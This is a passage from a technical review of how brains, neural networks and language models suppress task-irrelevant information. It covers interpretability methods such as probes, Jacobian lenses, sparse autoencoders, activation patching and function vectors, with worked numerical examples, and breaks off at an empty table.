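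A weaker signal in the frontal cortex would not settle the question either, because a signal's effect also depends on the selection vector. With s = (1, 0), an input of (1, 0) changes the total by 1, while an input of (0, 2) is twice as strong but doesn't change it.

### Is the irrelevant feature weaker after all?

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, showed that the same architecture can learn different mechanisms for the same task, depending on the size of its weights before training. They trained simple networks without recurrent connections to judge an image by one of two features. Networks that started with large weights kept both features in their hidden units and learned mostly by changing their output weights. Those that started with small weights learned to attenuate the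 irrelevant feature in the hidden units. The large-weight networks learned up to ten times faster, but the small-weight networks were more robust to noise.

Flesch and colleagues then scanned people's brains while they judged pictures of trees by the density of their leaves or of their branches. In parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, the activity patterns resembled those of the small-weight networks, with the irrelevant feature compressed. Decoders trained on a feature when it was relevant still worked in the early visual cortex when it was irrelevant, but not reliably in the frontal and parietal regions. A decoder could also fail because the feature had moved to another direction, so the stronger evidence for compression is the overall pattern of similarities between the responses to different trees.

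Flesch and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings from Mante and colleagues' monkeys and reported compression there. The support was strong in one monkey, but the other's activity was strongly biased towards a single feature. In a correction later that year, Flesch and colleagues acknowledged swapping the colour and motion labels in the figures of this reanalysis.

The more serious problem was a confound, described in *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023), a note signed by members of both groups. Each direction of motion always went with the same target side, so when motion was relevant, it was correlated with the monkey's eye movement. Many neurons in the frontal eye fields respond strongly to an upcoming eye movement. Their activity would inflate the apparent motion signal only when motion was relevant, which would look like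 compression.

Mante and colleagues had separated the response from the sensory signals before comparing contexts, and had defined colour evidence by the side it favoured, whereas the reanalysis used red and green. According to the note, a simulation with uncompressed inputs reproduced the result that had looked like compression. The two groups agreed that the monkey data are consistent with largely uncompressed inputs. The human results do not have this problem, because the experiment balanced the response buttons against the judgements.

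### A small circuit inside the recordings

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, reopened the question with another analysis of the same monkey recordings. Regression finds directions that correlate with motion, colour or choice, but it does not model how these variables affect one another. Langdon and Engel fitted a small circuit with eight nodes, two each for context, motion, colour and choice. The activity x of the nodes follows

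dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec · x + w_in · u)

where u contains the task inputs, w_in passes them to the nodes, w_rec contains the connections between nodes, and f sets negative values to zero. A matrix Q maps the nodes onto the recorded neurons, so that their activity is y = Qx. The fit has to reproduce both the neural activity and the correct choices, and it estimates the directions in Q together with the connections.

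Langdon and Engel first tried the method on trained recurrent networks of 50 units, where they could check the answer. In the fitted circuit, the context nodes inhibited the sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. When Langdon and Engel weakened the corresponding connections in the full network, colour began to affect the network's choices even when it was irrelevant, as they had predicted from the circuit. The solutions of the 200 networks they trained fell into three clusters, and each cluster used a form of this inhibition.

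The circuits fitted to the monkey recordings had the same kind of inhibition. The signal along their motion and colour directions was clearly weaker when the feature was irrelevant. Langdon and Engel then fitted the model again with w_rec set to zero, so that the nodes could not affect one another. This fit gave different directions with little suppression along them, consistent with the earlier regression results.

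An invented example shows how both results can come from one population of neurons. Suppose the population's activity encodes motion along two directions, A and B. The motion signal along A always has strength 1. Along B, it has strength 1 when motion is relevant and 0.2 when it is not, and only B feeds the choice. A decoder trained to report motion in both contexts will rely on A, which works equally well in both, so it will show no suppression. Yet the network attenuates the distractor along B, and the distractor signal along A does not affect the choice.

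Langdon and Engel found a case like this in one of their trained networks. A decoder could read irrelevant motion from the network's activity with no noticeable suppression, but pushing the activity along the decoder's direction hardly changed the network's choices. Pushing it by the same amount along the circuit's motion direction did change them.

They could not run this test on the monkeys. As indirect evidence, they compared correct and incorrect answers on trials where colour and motion called for different choices. The irrelevant signal was less suppressed when the monkey made an error, as one would expect if suppression helps it choose correctly. Langdon and Engel also checked that a correlation with the monkey's choice did not explain the suppression, the kind of problem that had undermined the earlier claim of compression. The error trials show only that weaker suppression correlates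 with errors, and the fitted directions account for just 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's.

The selection vector and the inhibitory circuit may describe the same mechanism. Langdon and Engel also found the selection-vector mechanism in their own networks, and they regard it as a local, linear description of the same inhibition. The dispute over the monkeys is therefore partly about which direction in neural activity counts as the motion signal. Regression on the recordings supports the view that the irrelevant signal is not read out, while the latent circuit supports the view that it is inhibited. The recordings alone cannot show which direction drives the monkey's choice.

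## How can suppression be detected inside a network?

Suppression is easier to test for in language models than in monkeys, because researchers can read and change any activation during a run. But each method detects only some kinds of suppression, and several give the same result for different mechanisms.

### Identical text under different instructions

The basic experiment is to give a model the same text under two instructions and compare the activations at the same token positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked a model either for the next word of a short passage or for a property of the text, such as its tense. The question came before the passage, which was identical in both prompts, so any difference in the activations at the passage's tokens had to come from the question.

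The question has to come before the passage because attention heads in these models attend only to the current position and earlier ones, so a question placed afterward cannot change the vectors inside the passage. The reverse order is therefore a useful control. If a model still ignores the distractor when the question comes last, the question cannot have removed or weakened the distractor in those vectors, and the selection must happen at later positions.

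Instructions also differ in ways that have nothing to do with selection. A longer instruction shifts the passage to later positions, and its wording itself affects the activations, so experiments need several wordings of each instruction. The effect of an instruction also varies by token. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) told 25 open-weight models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated concept such as bread, and discarded inaccurate copies. The instruction to think about the concept had its strongest effect at punctuation and determiners such as "the", so comparing a comma in one run with a noun in another would mix the effect of the instruction with that of the token.

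### Why one baseline is not enough

An instruction to ignore a concept usually has to name it, and naming it can activate the network's representation of it. The experiment therefore needs one prompt that never mentions the concept, one that mentions it without saying what to do with it, and one that says to ignore it.

Suppose a concept has strength 0 when the prompt never mentions it, 4 when the prompt only mentions it, and 1.5 when the prompt says to ignore it. The instruction raised the concept's strength by 1.5 compared with no mention, an increase known as the white-bear effect, but lowered it by 2.5 compared with only a mention. A study with only the first baseline would conclude that the instruction backfired, while one with only the second would conclude that it worked.

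Gurnee and colleagues included all three conditions and found that merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. Kowalski and colleagues compared "do not think about" only with a prompt that never named the concept. If the concept is equally active under both prompts, the model may have suppressed it after the mention activated it, or the mention may never have activated it.

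The conditions have to change when the distractor is part of the stimulus, as in the Stroop task. For the word RED printed in blue ink, the conditions could be blue ink without a colour word, RED in blue ink with an unrelated task such as counting the letters, and RED in blue ink with the instruction to name the ink colour.

It also helps to know how the measure responds when the feature really changes. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, and also gave it real Python code. Without the real Python for comparison, a reading that didn't change after the instruction could mean that the measure was insensitive.

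### Probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes the result into a value between 0 and 1. The probe reports that the feature is present when p is above 0.5.

A probe can learn any difference between its two sets of training texts, so the sets should differ in the concept and little else. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of short texts with the same sentence structure, in which one text expressed a concept such as ambition and the other did not. They then had a prompted language model label every text and kept only the pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 texts for ambition.

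Researchers also checked whether a probe had found the concept in the activations or had learned to compute it itself. They trained some probes on random labels and others on activations from random tokens, then tested them on the real data. A sharp drop in accuracy means the original probe relied on information in the activations. They also compressed the activations to limit what a probe could learn, and probes with fewer than 80 parameters still had good accuracy.

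Passing these tests does not mean the model uses the feature, as the case of non-reading shows. A failed probe is also ambiguous. If a probe trained under one instruction fails under another, the distractor may be gone, weaker, or encoded in a different direction. Training a new probe under the second instruction can tell these apart. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still there. If even a nonlinear probe trained on plenty of data fails, the network has probably removed the information, although another classifier might still find it.

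A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of attenuation, because a distractor that falls from strength 3 to 0.6 may still be easy to classify if there is little noise. Researchers should instead measure the probe's output, w · h, for inputs with and without the distractor, and compare the gap between instructions. If those inputs score 3 and 0 under one instruction and 5 and 2 under another, the output is 2 higher for both, but the gap is still 3, so the distractor is encoded just as strongly.

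### Projection onto a concept direction

A simpler method than training a classifier is to estimate one direction for the concept and measure how far each activation extends along it. To get a direction for "bread", Kowalski and colleagues ran the prompt "Tell me about bread" and took the residual stream at the last token. They then subtracted the average vector from the same prompt with 99 unrelated words. If ĉ is this direction scaled to length 1, and r is the activation at some token, the projection is

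r · ĉ = ‖r‖ × cos(r, ĉ)

where ‖r‖ is the length of r and the cosine measures how closely the two directions agree.

To compare conditions, they used the sensitivity index d′, the difference between the mean projections divided by the standard deviation of the baseline. If the mean is 5 with an instruction to think about bread and 2 without one, and the baseline varies across sentences with a standard deviation of 1.5, then

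d′ = (5 − 2)/1.5 = 2

If an instruction not to think about bread gives a mean of 1.4, then d′ = (1.4 − 2)/1.5 = −0.4, slightly below the baseline. Because d′ depends on the baseline standard deviation, a large d′ does not necessarily mean a large effect on the model's behaviour. If the standard deviation were 0.5, the same change from 2 to 5 would give a d′ of 6 instead of 2. Kowalski and colleagues also reported the layer with the largest average effect. They acknowledge that this choice makes the score positive even when the instruction does nothing.

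The cosine alone can give a false impression of suppression. Suppose the concept contributes 3 to a vector and everything else contributes 4 at right angles to it. The vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. If the other content grows to 8, the length becomes √(9 + 64) ≈ 8.54 and the cosine falls to 0.35, though the concept is as strong as before, with a projection of 3 in both cases.

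The cosine is still useful because a block that first rescales the vector receives a weaker concept signal when the vector's other content grows. A lower cosine with an unchanged projection therefore suggests relative suppression, while a fall in both would be consistent with attenuation.

The cosine and the projection gave different results in one of the models that Kowalski and colleagues tested, Gemma 3 27B. In its later layers, "do not think about" left the cosine above the baseline, but the vectors became shorter, which brought the projection closer to the baseline. Kowalski and colleagues preferred the projection because it reflects changes in both direction and length. But if the next block rescales the vector, the shorter length does little to reduce the concept's influence.

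An instruction can also raise activation along many directions at once. In one experiment, Kowalski and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the average rise for 29 concepts that the instruction had not named. Even then, a direction may capture more than the intended concept. *J-Space* (2026), a community article comparing methods for reading language models, points out that a direction built from contrasting examples can include any other differences between them.

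### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

Probes and concept directions require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A lens instead translates an activation into a ranked list of words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's own final step to an intermediate vector h:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm is the final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers represent information differently, so the predicted words are often meaningless there.

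The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, corrects for this difference. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes, which here records how a small change to each number in an intermediate vector affects each number in a final vector. For layer ℓ, the lens uses an average of many such matrices:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over 1,000 ordinary texts, over positions t in each text, and over every position t′ from t onwards. Including later positions means that the lens picks up words the model might say in the future as well as the next one. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix before the final step:

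J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

*J-Space* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, using an unfinished sentence about what "the animal that spins webs" has. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more broadly on six sets of prompts, each with a known concept that the model must infer but not output. The J-lens did better than the logit lens on every set. It also did better than the tuned lens, which trains a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, so it is poorly suited to finding a distractor that the model represented and then suppressed.

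The averaging limits how well the J-lens can detect suppression. Suppose a direction raises the logit of "red" by 2 in half of all contexts and has no effect in the other half. The lens shows an effect of 1 in every context. If the direction instead lowers the logit by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 and the lens shows no effect. The matrix J_ℓ is also the same for every instruction, so the J-lens cannot detect non-reading. If an instruction makes later layers stop responding to "red", the word still appears in the lens at full strength.

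A word can also drop out of the top ten with no change in its own score, because other words rose above it, so relative suppression could look like removal. Each word has its own direction in the J-lens, so researchers can measure the projection onto that direction instead of relying on the word's rank.

Information can be present in the network even when the J-lens does not show the word for it. Gurnee and colleagues found cases in which the model used the tense of a passage correctly, although the word "past" never appeared in the lens. The basic method also covers only single-token words, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". In the models they studied, the readings were mostly noise in the first third of the layers and showed the next token in the last few. The J-lens can therefore show that a concept has become less available for the model to put into words, but testing whether the concept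 has been removed would also require probes.

### Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on from a model's activations. It then describes each activation as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

in which nearly all the strengths fᵢ are zero. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. An attribution graph connects the features that are active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributes to later features and to the logits.

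Both methods list only active features, so they can miss suppression. Suppose a model has to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in blue, and removes the word. The SAE would then list a feature for blue ink but none for the word. An attribution graph of that run would look as if the model had seen only blue ink. It would not show that a component had switched off the word feature, or which one.

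SAE thresholds can also make a weakened distractor look as if it has been removed. If a feature becomes active only above 1, a distractor that has fallen from 3 to 0.6 gets a strength of zero. A distractor may also be missing because the SAE's dictionary has no feature for it. Abdelwahab and colleagues note that researchers cannot choose in advance which concepts an SAE will learn.

A second run helps with the first two problems. Researchers can list every feature that is active under either instruction and look for those that are inactive under the other. An inactive feature still has an input, but it is below the threshold. Researchers can split that input into contributions from earlier heads and MLPs and find which ones lowered it.

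Attribution graphs are better at detecting cancellation, because the component that opposes the distractor is active and its effect appears as a negative link to the distractor's logit. Non-routing is harder to explain because the graphs usually treat attention weights as fixed. They show what a head moved, but not why it read one position rather than another.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution also looks for components that oppose an answer, but it does not need a dictionary. It uses the split of each logit into contributions from the model's components. If a component adds the vector o to the final residual stream, its contribution to the margin between "blue" and "red" is

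o · (u_blue − u_red)

where u_blue and u_red are the two words' directions in the unembedding matrix, with the final rescaling held fixed.

In the earlier cancellation example, the method shows the word's contribution of −3 and the opposing head's +2.5 separately, while the logits show only the total margin of +0.5.

A head could increase the margin by raising the "blue" logit or by lowering the "red" logit, so researchers need to look at the two separately. Even a negative contribution to "red" may not be suppression, because a head that lowers every logit by 2 does not change any probability. To count as suppression, the contribution to "red" has to be more negative than the head's average contribution to the other words. It should also become more negative when the instruction makes the word irrelevant, since a head that lowers "red" equally under every instruction is not responding to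 the task.

Direct logit attribution measures only what a component writes directly towards the output. An early head might help a later head avoid the distractor and still have a direct contribution of zero. The method also cannot distinguish between removal, attenuation and non-routing, because the distractor's direct contribution is small in all three cases.

### Activation patching and ablation

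The methods so far measure activations without changing them. Activation patching tests for causal effects by copying an activation from one run into another. In the earlier example of non-routing, replacing the head's output with its output from a run without selection lowers the margin from +0.7 to −2, so the head's output accounts for the whole difference of 2.7.

Patching can also distinguish the two forms of non-routing. Researchers can copy only the attention weights to test whether the head reads a different position, or only the vectors it carries to test whether their content has changed.

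Patching can also target a single concept. Gurnee and colleagues measured an activation's component along the J-lens direction for each of two words, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the activation unchanged. When the model was asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, swapping "spider" with "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6.

Ablation removes something instead of replacing it. Researchers can set a head's output to zero, or delete a direction v of length 1 from an activation by computing

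h − (h · v)v

Any large change may disturb a model, so an ablation needs a control of similar size. Gurnee and colleagues compared ablating a set of attention heads with ablating equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. They also compared ablating one concept's direction with making an equally large change along the direction of another concept in the same category.

Later layers can compensate for an ablation. The head that opposes "red" adds 2.5 to the margin. If a later head that normally adds nothing adds 2 when the first is missing, ablating the first lowers the margin only from +0.5 to 0. Researchers might conclude that the first head hardly matters, although direct logit attribution gives it a contribution of 2.5. If they hold the later head at its normal output during the ablation, the margin falls to −2. The drop of 0.5 measures what the model loses in practice, while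 the drop of 2.5 measures what the first head contributes when everything works normally.

A model can also rebuild a concept from other traces of it. Gurnee and colleagues found this with 90 prompts that required an unstated intermediate fact, such as a country. They split the direction for that fact into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. When they replaced the remainder with the one from another fact, the answer changed to match the new fact on 28% of prompts. The rate fell to 6% when they also held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values throughout the run. Later layers had evidently used the remainder to rebuild the new fact in the form the answer depends on. Similarly, a distractor deleted at one layer might return a few layers later, so researchers should measure it after the ablation and, if necessary, delete it at every layer.

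Interventions can also put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Setting a head's output to zero may do this if that output is never normally near zero. Copying a head's output from a word-reading run into an ink-naming run may also do this, because the later layers may never have processed one task's routing together with the other task's instruction. The resulting effect shows what the model can do under that change, but not necessarily what it does on ordinary prompts.

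Replacing a component's output with its average, or with its output from a real run, is usually safer than replacing it with zero, though the resulting combination of activations may still be new to the network. Researchers can also keep each change within the range they observe on real prompts, and check whether smaller changes have proportionally smaller effects. Holding later components fixed, as in the test for compensation, also creates an artificial state, so it is best to report results with and without this step.

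### A sequence of tests

A sequence of measurements can separate all six mechanisms, but no single method can. The table applies one such sequence to the invented example, in which the ink normally has strength 1 and the word strength 3. "On arrival" means after attention has brought the word to the answer position but before later components change it. The last column shows how much the margin changes when researchers add 0.5 to the word's strength just before the readout.

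| Mechanism | Word at source | Word on arrival | Word before readout | Ink before readout | Effect of adding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Attenuation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Non-reading | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Non-routing | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cancellation | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Relative suppression | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.5 |

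Researchers first measure the distractor's strength at its source, along a fixed direction, both when the instruction makes it relevant and when the instruction makes it irrelevant. They also train new probes in case the direction has changed. The evidence favours removal if no probe can find the distractor at any layer when it is irrelevant. It favours attenuation if probes still find the distractor but it is weaker in every direction that encodes it. In that case, restoring its normal strength should bring back the wrong answer.

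If the distractor has full strength at the source, the next step is to trace it to the answer position. A weak signal there suggests non-routing, and patching the responsible heads should restore it. If the signal arrives at full strength and weakens later, direct logit attribution can help find a component that opposes it. Replacing that component's output with its output from a run without selection should restore the distractor, unless later components compensate. When the distractor and the answer share a position, as in CLIP's final image vector, this step can only test for cancellation.

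If the distractor is still at full strength just before the readout, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. In the example, adding 0.5 to the word leaves the margin at +1 under non-reading but lowers it to +0.5 under relative suppression. Researchers first need to check that the same change affects the answer when the word is relevant. Otherwise, they may be changing a direction that the model never uses, like the decoder direction that Langdon and Engel found in one of their recurrent networks.

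Rescaling complicates this last test. If a block rescales the vector, amplifying the ink from 1 to 4 reduces the block's response to a small change in the word to about 63% of its original strength. A partial loss of response could therefore come from relative suppression rather than from the block not reading the word. Holding the rescaling fixed distinguishes the two. If relative suppression is responsible, returning the ink to its normal strength should also bring back the wrong answer.

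When a model combines mechanisms, researchers have to reverse them together as well as separately. In the earlier example, the model halves the word's strength twice, and the margin is +0.25, compared with −2 without selection. Reversing either step alone lowers the margin to −0.5, one third of the way to −2, and reversing both lowers it to −2. Adding either step alone to a run without selection raises the margin from −2 to −0.5, two thirds of the way to +0.25. The same step therefore accounts for one third or two thirds of the selection, depending on whether the other step is already in place.

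## How does an instruction or a set of examples change what the same components do?

An instruction or a set of examples can act only through a model's activations, so researchers have looked for the part of the activations that encodes the current task. They usually test a candidate by copying it from a run with the instruction or examples into a run without them, then checking whether the model performs the task.

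### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, called this part of the activations a task vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a closely related vector, which they called a function vector. A typical prompt shows the task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the model should answer "slow".

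A task vector comes from the residual stream at the arrow tokens, usually in a middle layer. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, averaged this activation over many prompts for the same task, so that the vector reflects the task rather than particular words. They added it to the activations of a prompt with no examples, such as "tall →". According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a task vector has formed if the model does about as well with it as with the examples, and better than with neither. The vector must also come from a prompt that does not contain the test word, so that it cannot carry the answer.

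A function vector is a sum of attention head outputs. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, describe how to build one. Researchers first average each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "hot → small, big → cold, fast →", which keeps the words and the format but no longer shows the task. On these shuffled prompts, they replace one head's output with its average and measure

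effect of the head = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head left alone)

If the probability of "slow" rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the head's effect is 0.10. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads (often 20) with the largest effects across tasks. Davidson and colleagues add it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers.

Todd and colleagues found that a function vector has almost no effect when added in late layers. It therefore needs later layers to act on it, rather than adding the answer directly to the output. They also found that it does more than make a fixed list of words more likely. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors can steer a model even on tasks where the logit lens does not decode the answer.

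Inserting one of these vectors changes which operation the model applies to a word. With an antonym vector, the model turns "hot" into "cold", and with a translation vector, it translates "hot" into French. But the answer "cold" does not show whether the model also computed the French translation and then suppressed it.

### Mixtures of tasks

A few examples may fit more than one task. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples before it. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied how a model represents its uncertainty about the task. They trained small transformers on artificial data, so they knew which task had produced each sequence. In one experiment, each sequence was a series of rolls of one die from a fixed set of biased dice, and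 the model had to predict the next roll.

Yan and colleagues define the task vector θₖ of die k as the average activation after a long series of rolls from that die, minus the average over all the dice. After a shorter series, the activation h is roughly

h ≈ μ + Σₖ βₖθₖ + ν

where μ is the average activation at that position and ν encodes the latest roll. The weights βₖ are never negative and sum to one. They approximate the probability of each die given the rolls so far.

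Suppose two dice are equally common. Die A shows a six half the time, and die B shows one a sixth of the time. After one six, the probability of A is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 0.75, so the activation should contain 0.75θ_A + 0.25θ_B. After a second six, the weights should be 0.9 and 0.1. Similarly, examples that fit both the animal rule and the location rule would leave a model with a mixture of two task vectors until another example fit only one of the rules.

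This account has limits. When the training set was varied enough, the models could also predict dice they had never seen, but they did so along directions nearly at right angles to the task vectors. In a task with hidden bracket sequences, where no short summary of the text is sufficient, the usual ways of extracting task vectors failed. Yan and colleagues found that 12 pretrained language models concentrate task information in their middle layers, but their evidence that the weights follow probabilities in a pretrained model comes from a single setting, in which the model infers a persona.

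### Do instructions and examples produce the same vector?

Using 50 datasets of simple tasks, Davidson and colleagues extended the function vector method to instructions, such as a request to map a country to its capital. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they compared it with uninformative text of similar length and probability, including instructions for other tasks. Adding an instruction's function vector to prompts with no instruction or examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

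However, the models relied mostly on different heads for instructions and examples. The top 20 heads for each had only 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Two random sets of 20 heads from these models would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is still greater than chance. Individual heads for examples also had larger effects, which suggests that the task information from instructions is spread over more of the network.

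Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from the larger size of the addition rather than from combining different information.

Davidson and colleagues also compared OLMo 2 models from four stages of training. Vectors from examples worked at every stage. Vectors from instructions became more effective after fine-tuning on example responses, and again after training on preferences between responses, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, made little difference. When the researchers inserted instruction vectors from fully trained models into their base models, accuracy rose substantially in three of the base models, though not in the Llama 3.2 models. Those three could evidently already act on the task information, so later training may mainly have taught them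 to extract it from an instruction.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that a shared representation might still exist in a form that this method misses. But their results are a reason not to assume that a head which selects features when the prompt gives examples also does so when the prompt gives an instruction.

### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to split task vectors into features, mainly in the small model Gemma 1 2B. An ordinary SAE returned more than ten features per vector, most of them irrelevant, partly because a task vector averages many activations while an SAE is trained on individual ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature strengths to keep the model's performance on the task high and the total strength low. This removed 50 to 80% of the active features and preserved the vector's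 effect.

Some of the remaining features, called task-execution features, are most active just before the model has to complete the task. In the phrase "hot and cold", for example, the antonym feature is active on "and". In prompts with examples, about 90% of the execution features' activation fell on the arrows.

They then found task-detection features, which become active once the text has completed an instance of the task. About 97% of these features' activation was on the answers in the examples. In "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the detection feature for antonyms would be active on "cold" and "small", and the execution feature would be active on the arrow after "fast".

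To test the connection, Kharlapenko and colleagues deleted the detection directions and held the attention patterns fixed. The matching execution features became much less active for most tasks, although the link was weak for two. Because the heads still read from the same positions, the change must have come from what the heads carried or what the MLPs computed.

Most execution features improved only one task when added to a bare prompt. Translation tasks shared a feature and needed a second one for the language. Circuits of 500 nodes recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average, so the account is incomplete. Turning a task on with an execution feature also does not show that the feature turns other tasks off.

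He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, looked for features that respond to instructions. They wrote each instruction in six ways, including in other languages, and ran 800 texts with and without the instruction. They scored each feature by the share of texts on which it was inactive without the instruction and active with it. This score can find features that an instruction switches on but not those it switches off, so it cannot detect suppression.

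No single feature made the model follow an instruction to translate into French, not even one active on words like "translated". Adding the top 15 features worked best, with about 25% of outputs following the instruction fully and about 70% at least partly, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Adding 30 features worked less well.

The features worked best in the last layer, whereas function vectors have almost no effect that late, so the two methods probably work differently. No heads or MLPs follow the last layer, so features added there can directly make French words more likely but cannot make later components translate. The generated words then become input for the next step, which may help the model continue in French.

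### Giving a robot the state of another task

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and controls a robot. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines why such models often carry out a familiar task when the instruction asks for something else. It analyzes 45 cases in which the model π0.5 switched to another task from its training. In 34 of them, the model's internal state was closer to the state for the task it carried out than to the state for any of the nine other candidate tasks. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified the task in 22 cases.

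The part of π0.5 that plans movements uses attention to read stored vectors for the images and the instruction. To test whether these vectors affect the movement, Chen and colleagues replaced them at every step while a simulated robot was working, using vectors computed from another task's instruction and opening image. They tried 50 pairs of tasks four times each.

With π0.5, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 control runs. With a second model, GR00T-N1.7, it did so in 121 of 200 runs and again in none of the control runs. The results varied greatly by pair. With π0.5, the arm ended nearer the other task's object in all four runs for 25 pairs and in no runs for 21. The robot never completed the other task, and it also stopped completing the original one, which it had completed in every control run.

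The robot had lost its live view of the scene, which may be why it could move towards an object but not finish the task. The inserted state also contained a frozen image of the other task's scene, so the arm may have moved towards where the object was in that image. Another test avoided this problem by keeping the current image and replacing the state for a single step with one from a different instruction. The resulting change in the planned movement was more similar to an expert's movement for the new task (mean cosine 0.44) than to an expert's movement for other tasks (0.18).

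These tests show that the task state can redirect movement. They leave open whether the model weakened its representation of the original object, because the main intervention replaced the whole state, including everything the model had encoded about the scene.

### The same facts under two instructions

In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) measured how individual heads respond when the task changes but the facts do not. Each prompt gives three facts about a small graph with points A, B and C: whether the links A→B, B→C and A→C are present. Under one instruction, the model must judge whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path. Under the other, it must judge whether the direct link A→C is present. If the path exists but the direct link does not, the correct answer is "true" under the first instruction and "false" under the second.

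Because the question comes after the facts, it cannot remove or attenuate them at their own tokens.

Mohapatra and Bassett changed a fact inside the network by adding the difference between the activations for "present" and "absent" at the fact's tokens before layer 12. This change moved the answer much further under an instruction that made the fact relevant than under one that didn't. The gap was 13 to 17 logits in Gemma-2-9B and 36 to 52 in Qwen3-14B, after subtracting the effect of random changes of equal size. Restoring later activations at the end of the prompt removed about half of this gap in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen.

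They also measured how strongly one component influences a later one. They chose three heads, H1 to H3, and a later point in the residual stream. At each of these they found a direction that separates the two instructions. They then pushed head i up and down along its direction by δ = 2 standard deviations and computed

Iᵢⱼ = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

where zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the positions of component j along its own direction after the upward and downward push, also in standard deviations. If these are +0.04 and −0.04, the influence is 0.08/4 = 0.02.

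In Falcon-H1-1.5B, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 for the path question to 0.024 for the direct link, while its influence on the later point in the stream fell from 0.045 to 0.035. These influences are small, but they show the same push can have different effects under different instructions. The pattern of influence also changed with the task in the other four models.

Mohapatra and Bassett compared each component's influence with its importance, meaning how much the answer margin falls when they replace the component's activation with an average. In four models, the pattern of influence changed more than the pattern of importance. But the later point in the residual stream accounted for at least 97.8% of the importance pattern's squared size, so that pattern could not change much. Among the heads alone, neither measure changed reliably more than the other.

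### Switching the task without changing the instruction

The most direct test used a simpler pair of questions, "Is the edge in Fact 1 present?" and the same question about Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett computed

Δ = mean activation for the Fact 2 question − mean activation for the Fact 1 question

from prompts where the two facts were both present or both absent. The right answer was then the same for both questions, so Δ could not simply encode "true" or "false". They added Δ before layer 12, from the token that specifies the fact to the end of the prompt. The written question still asked about Fact 1. They also subtracted Δ from prompts that asked about Fact 2.

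Gemma and Qwen switched to the other question's answer on all 512 prompts where the two answers differed, and kept the right answer on all 512 where they agreed. Random edits of the same size never changed the answer. In Gemma, the average margin for the written question's answer fell from +8.99 to −8.97 logits.

The table shows how strongly H2 and H3 responded to each fact when the written question was about Fact 1. A head's response to a fact is the average squared distance between its outputs with the fact present and with it absent, measured at the last token of the prompt.

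| Model and head | Fact 1, before → after edit | Fact 2, before → after edit | Fact 3, before → after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
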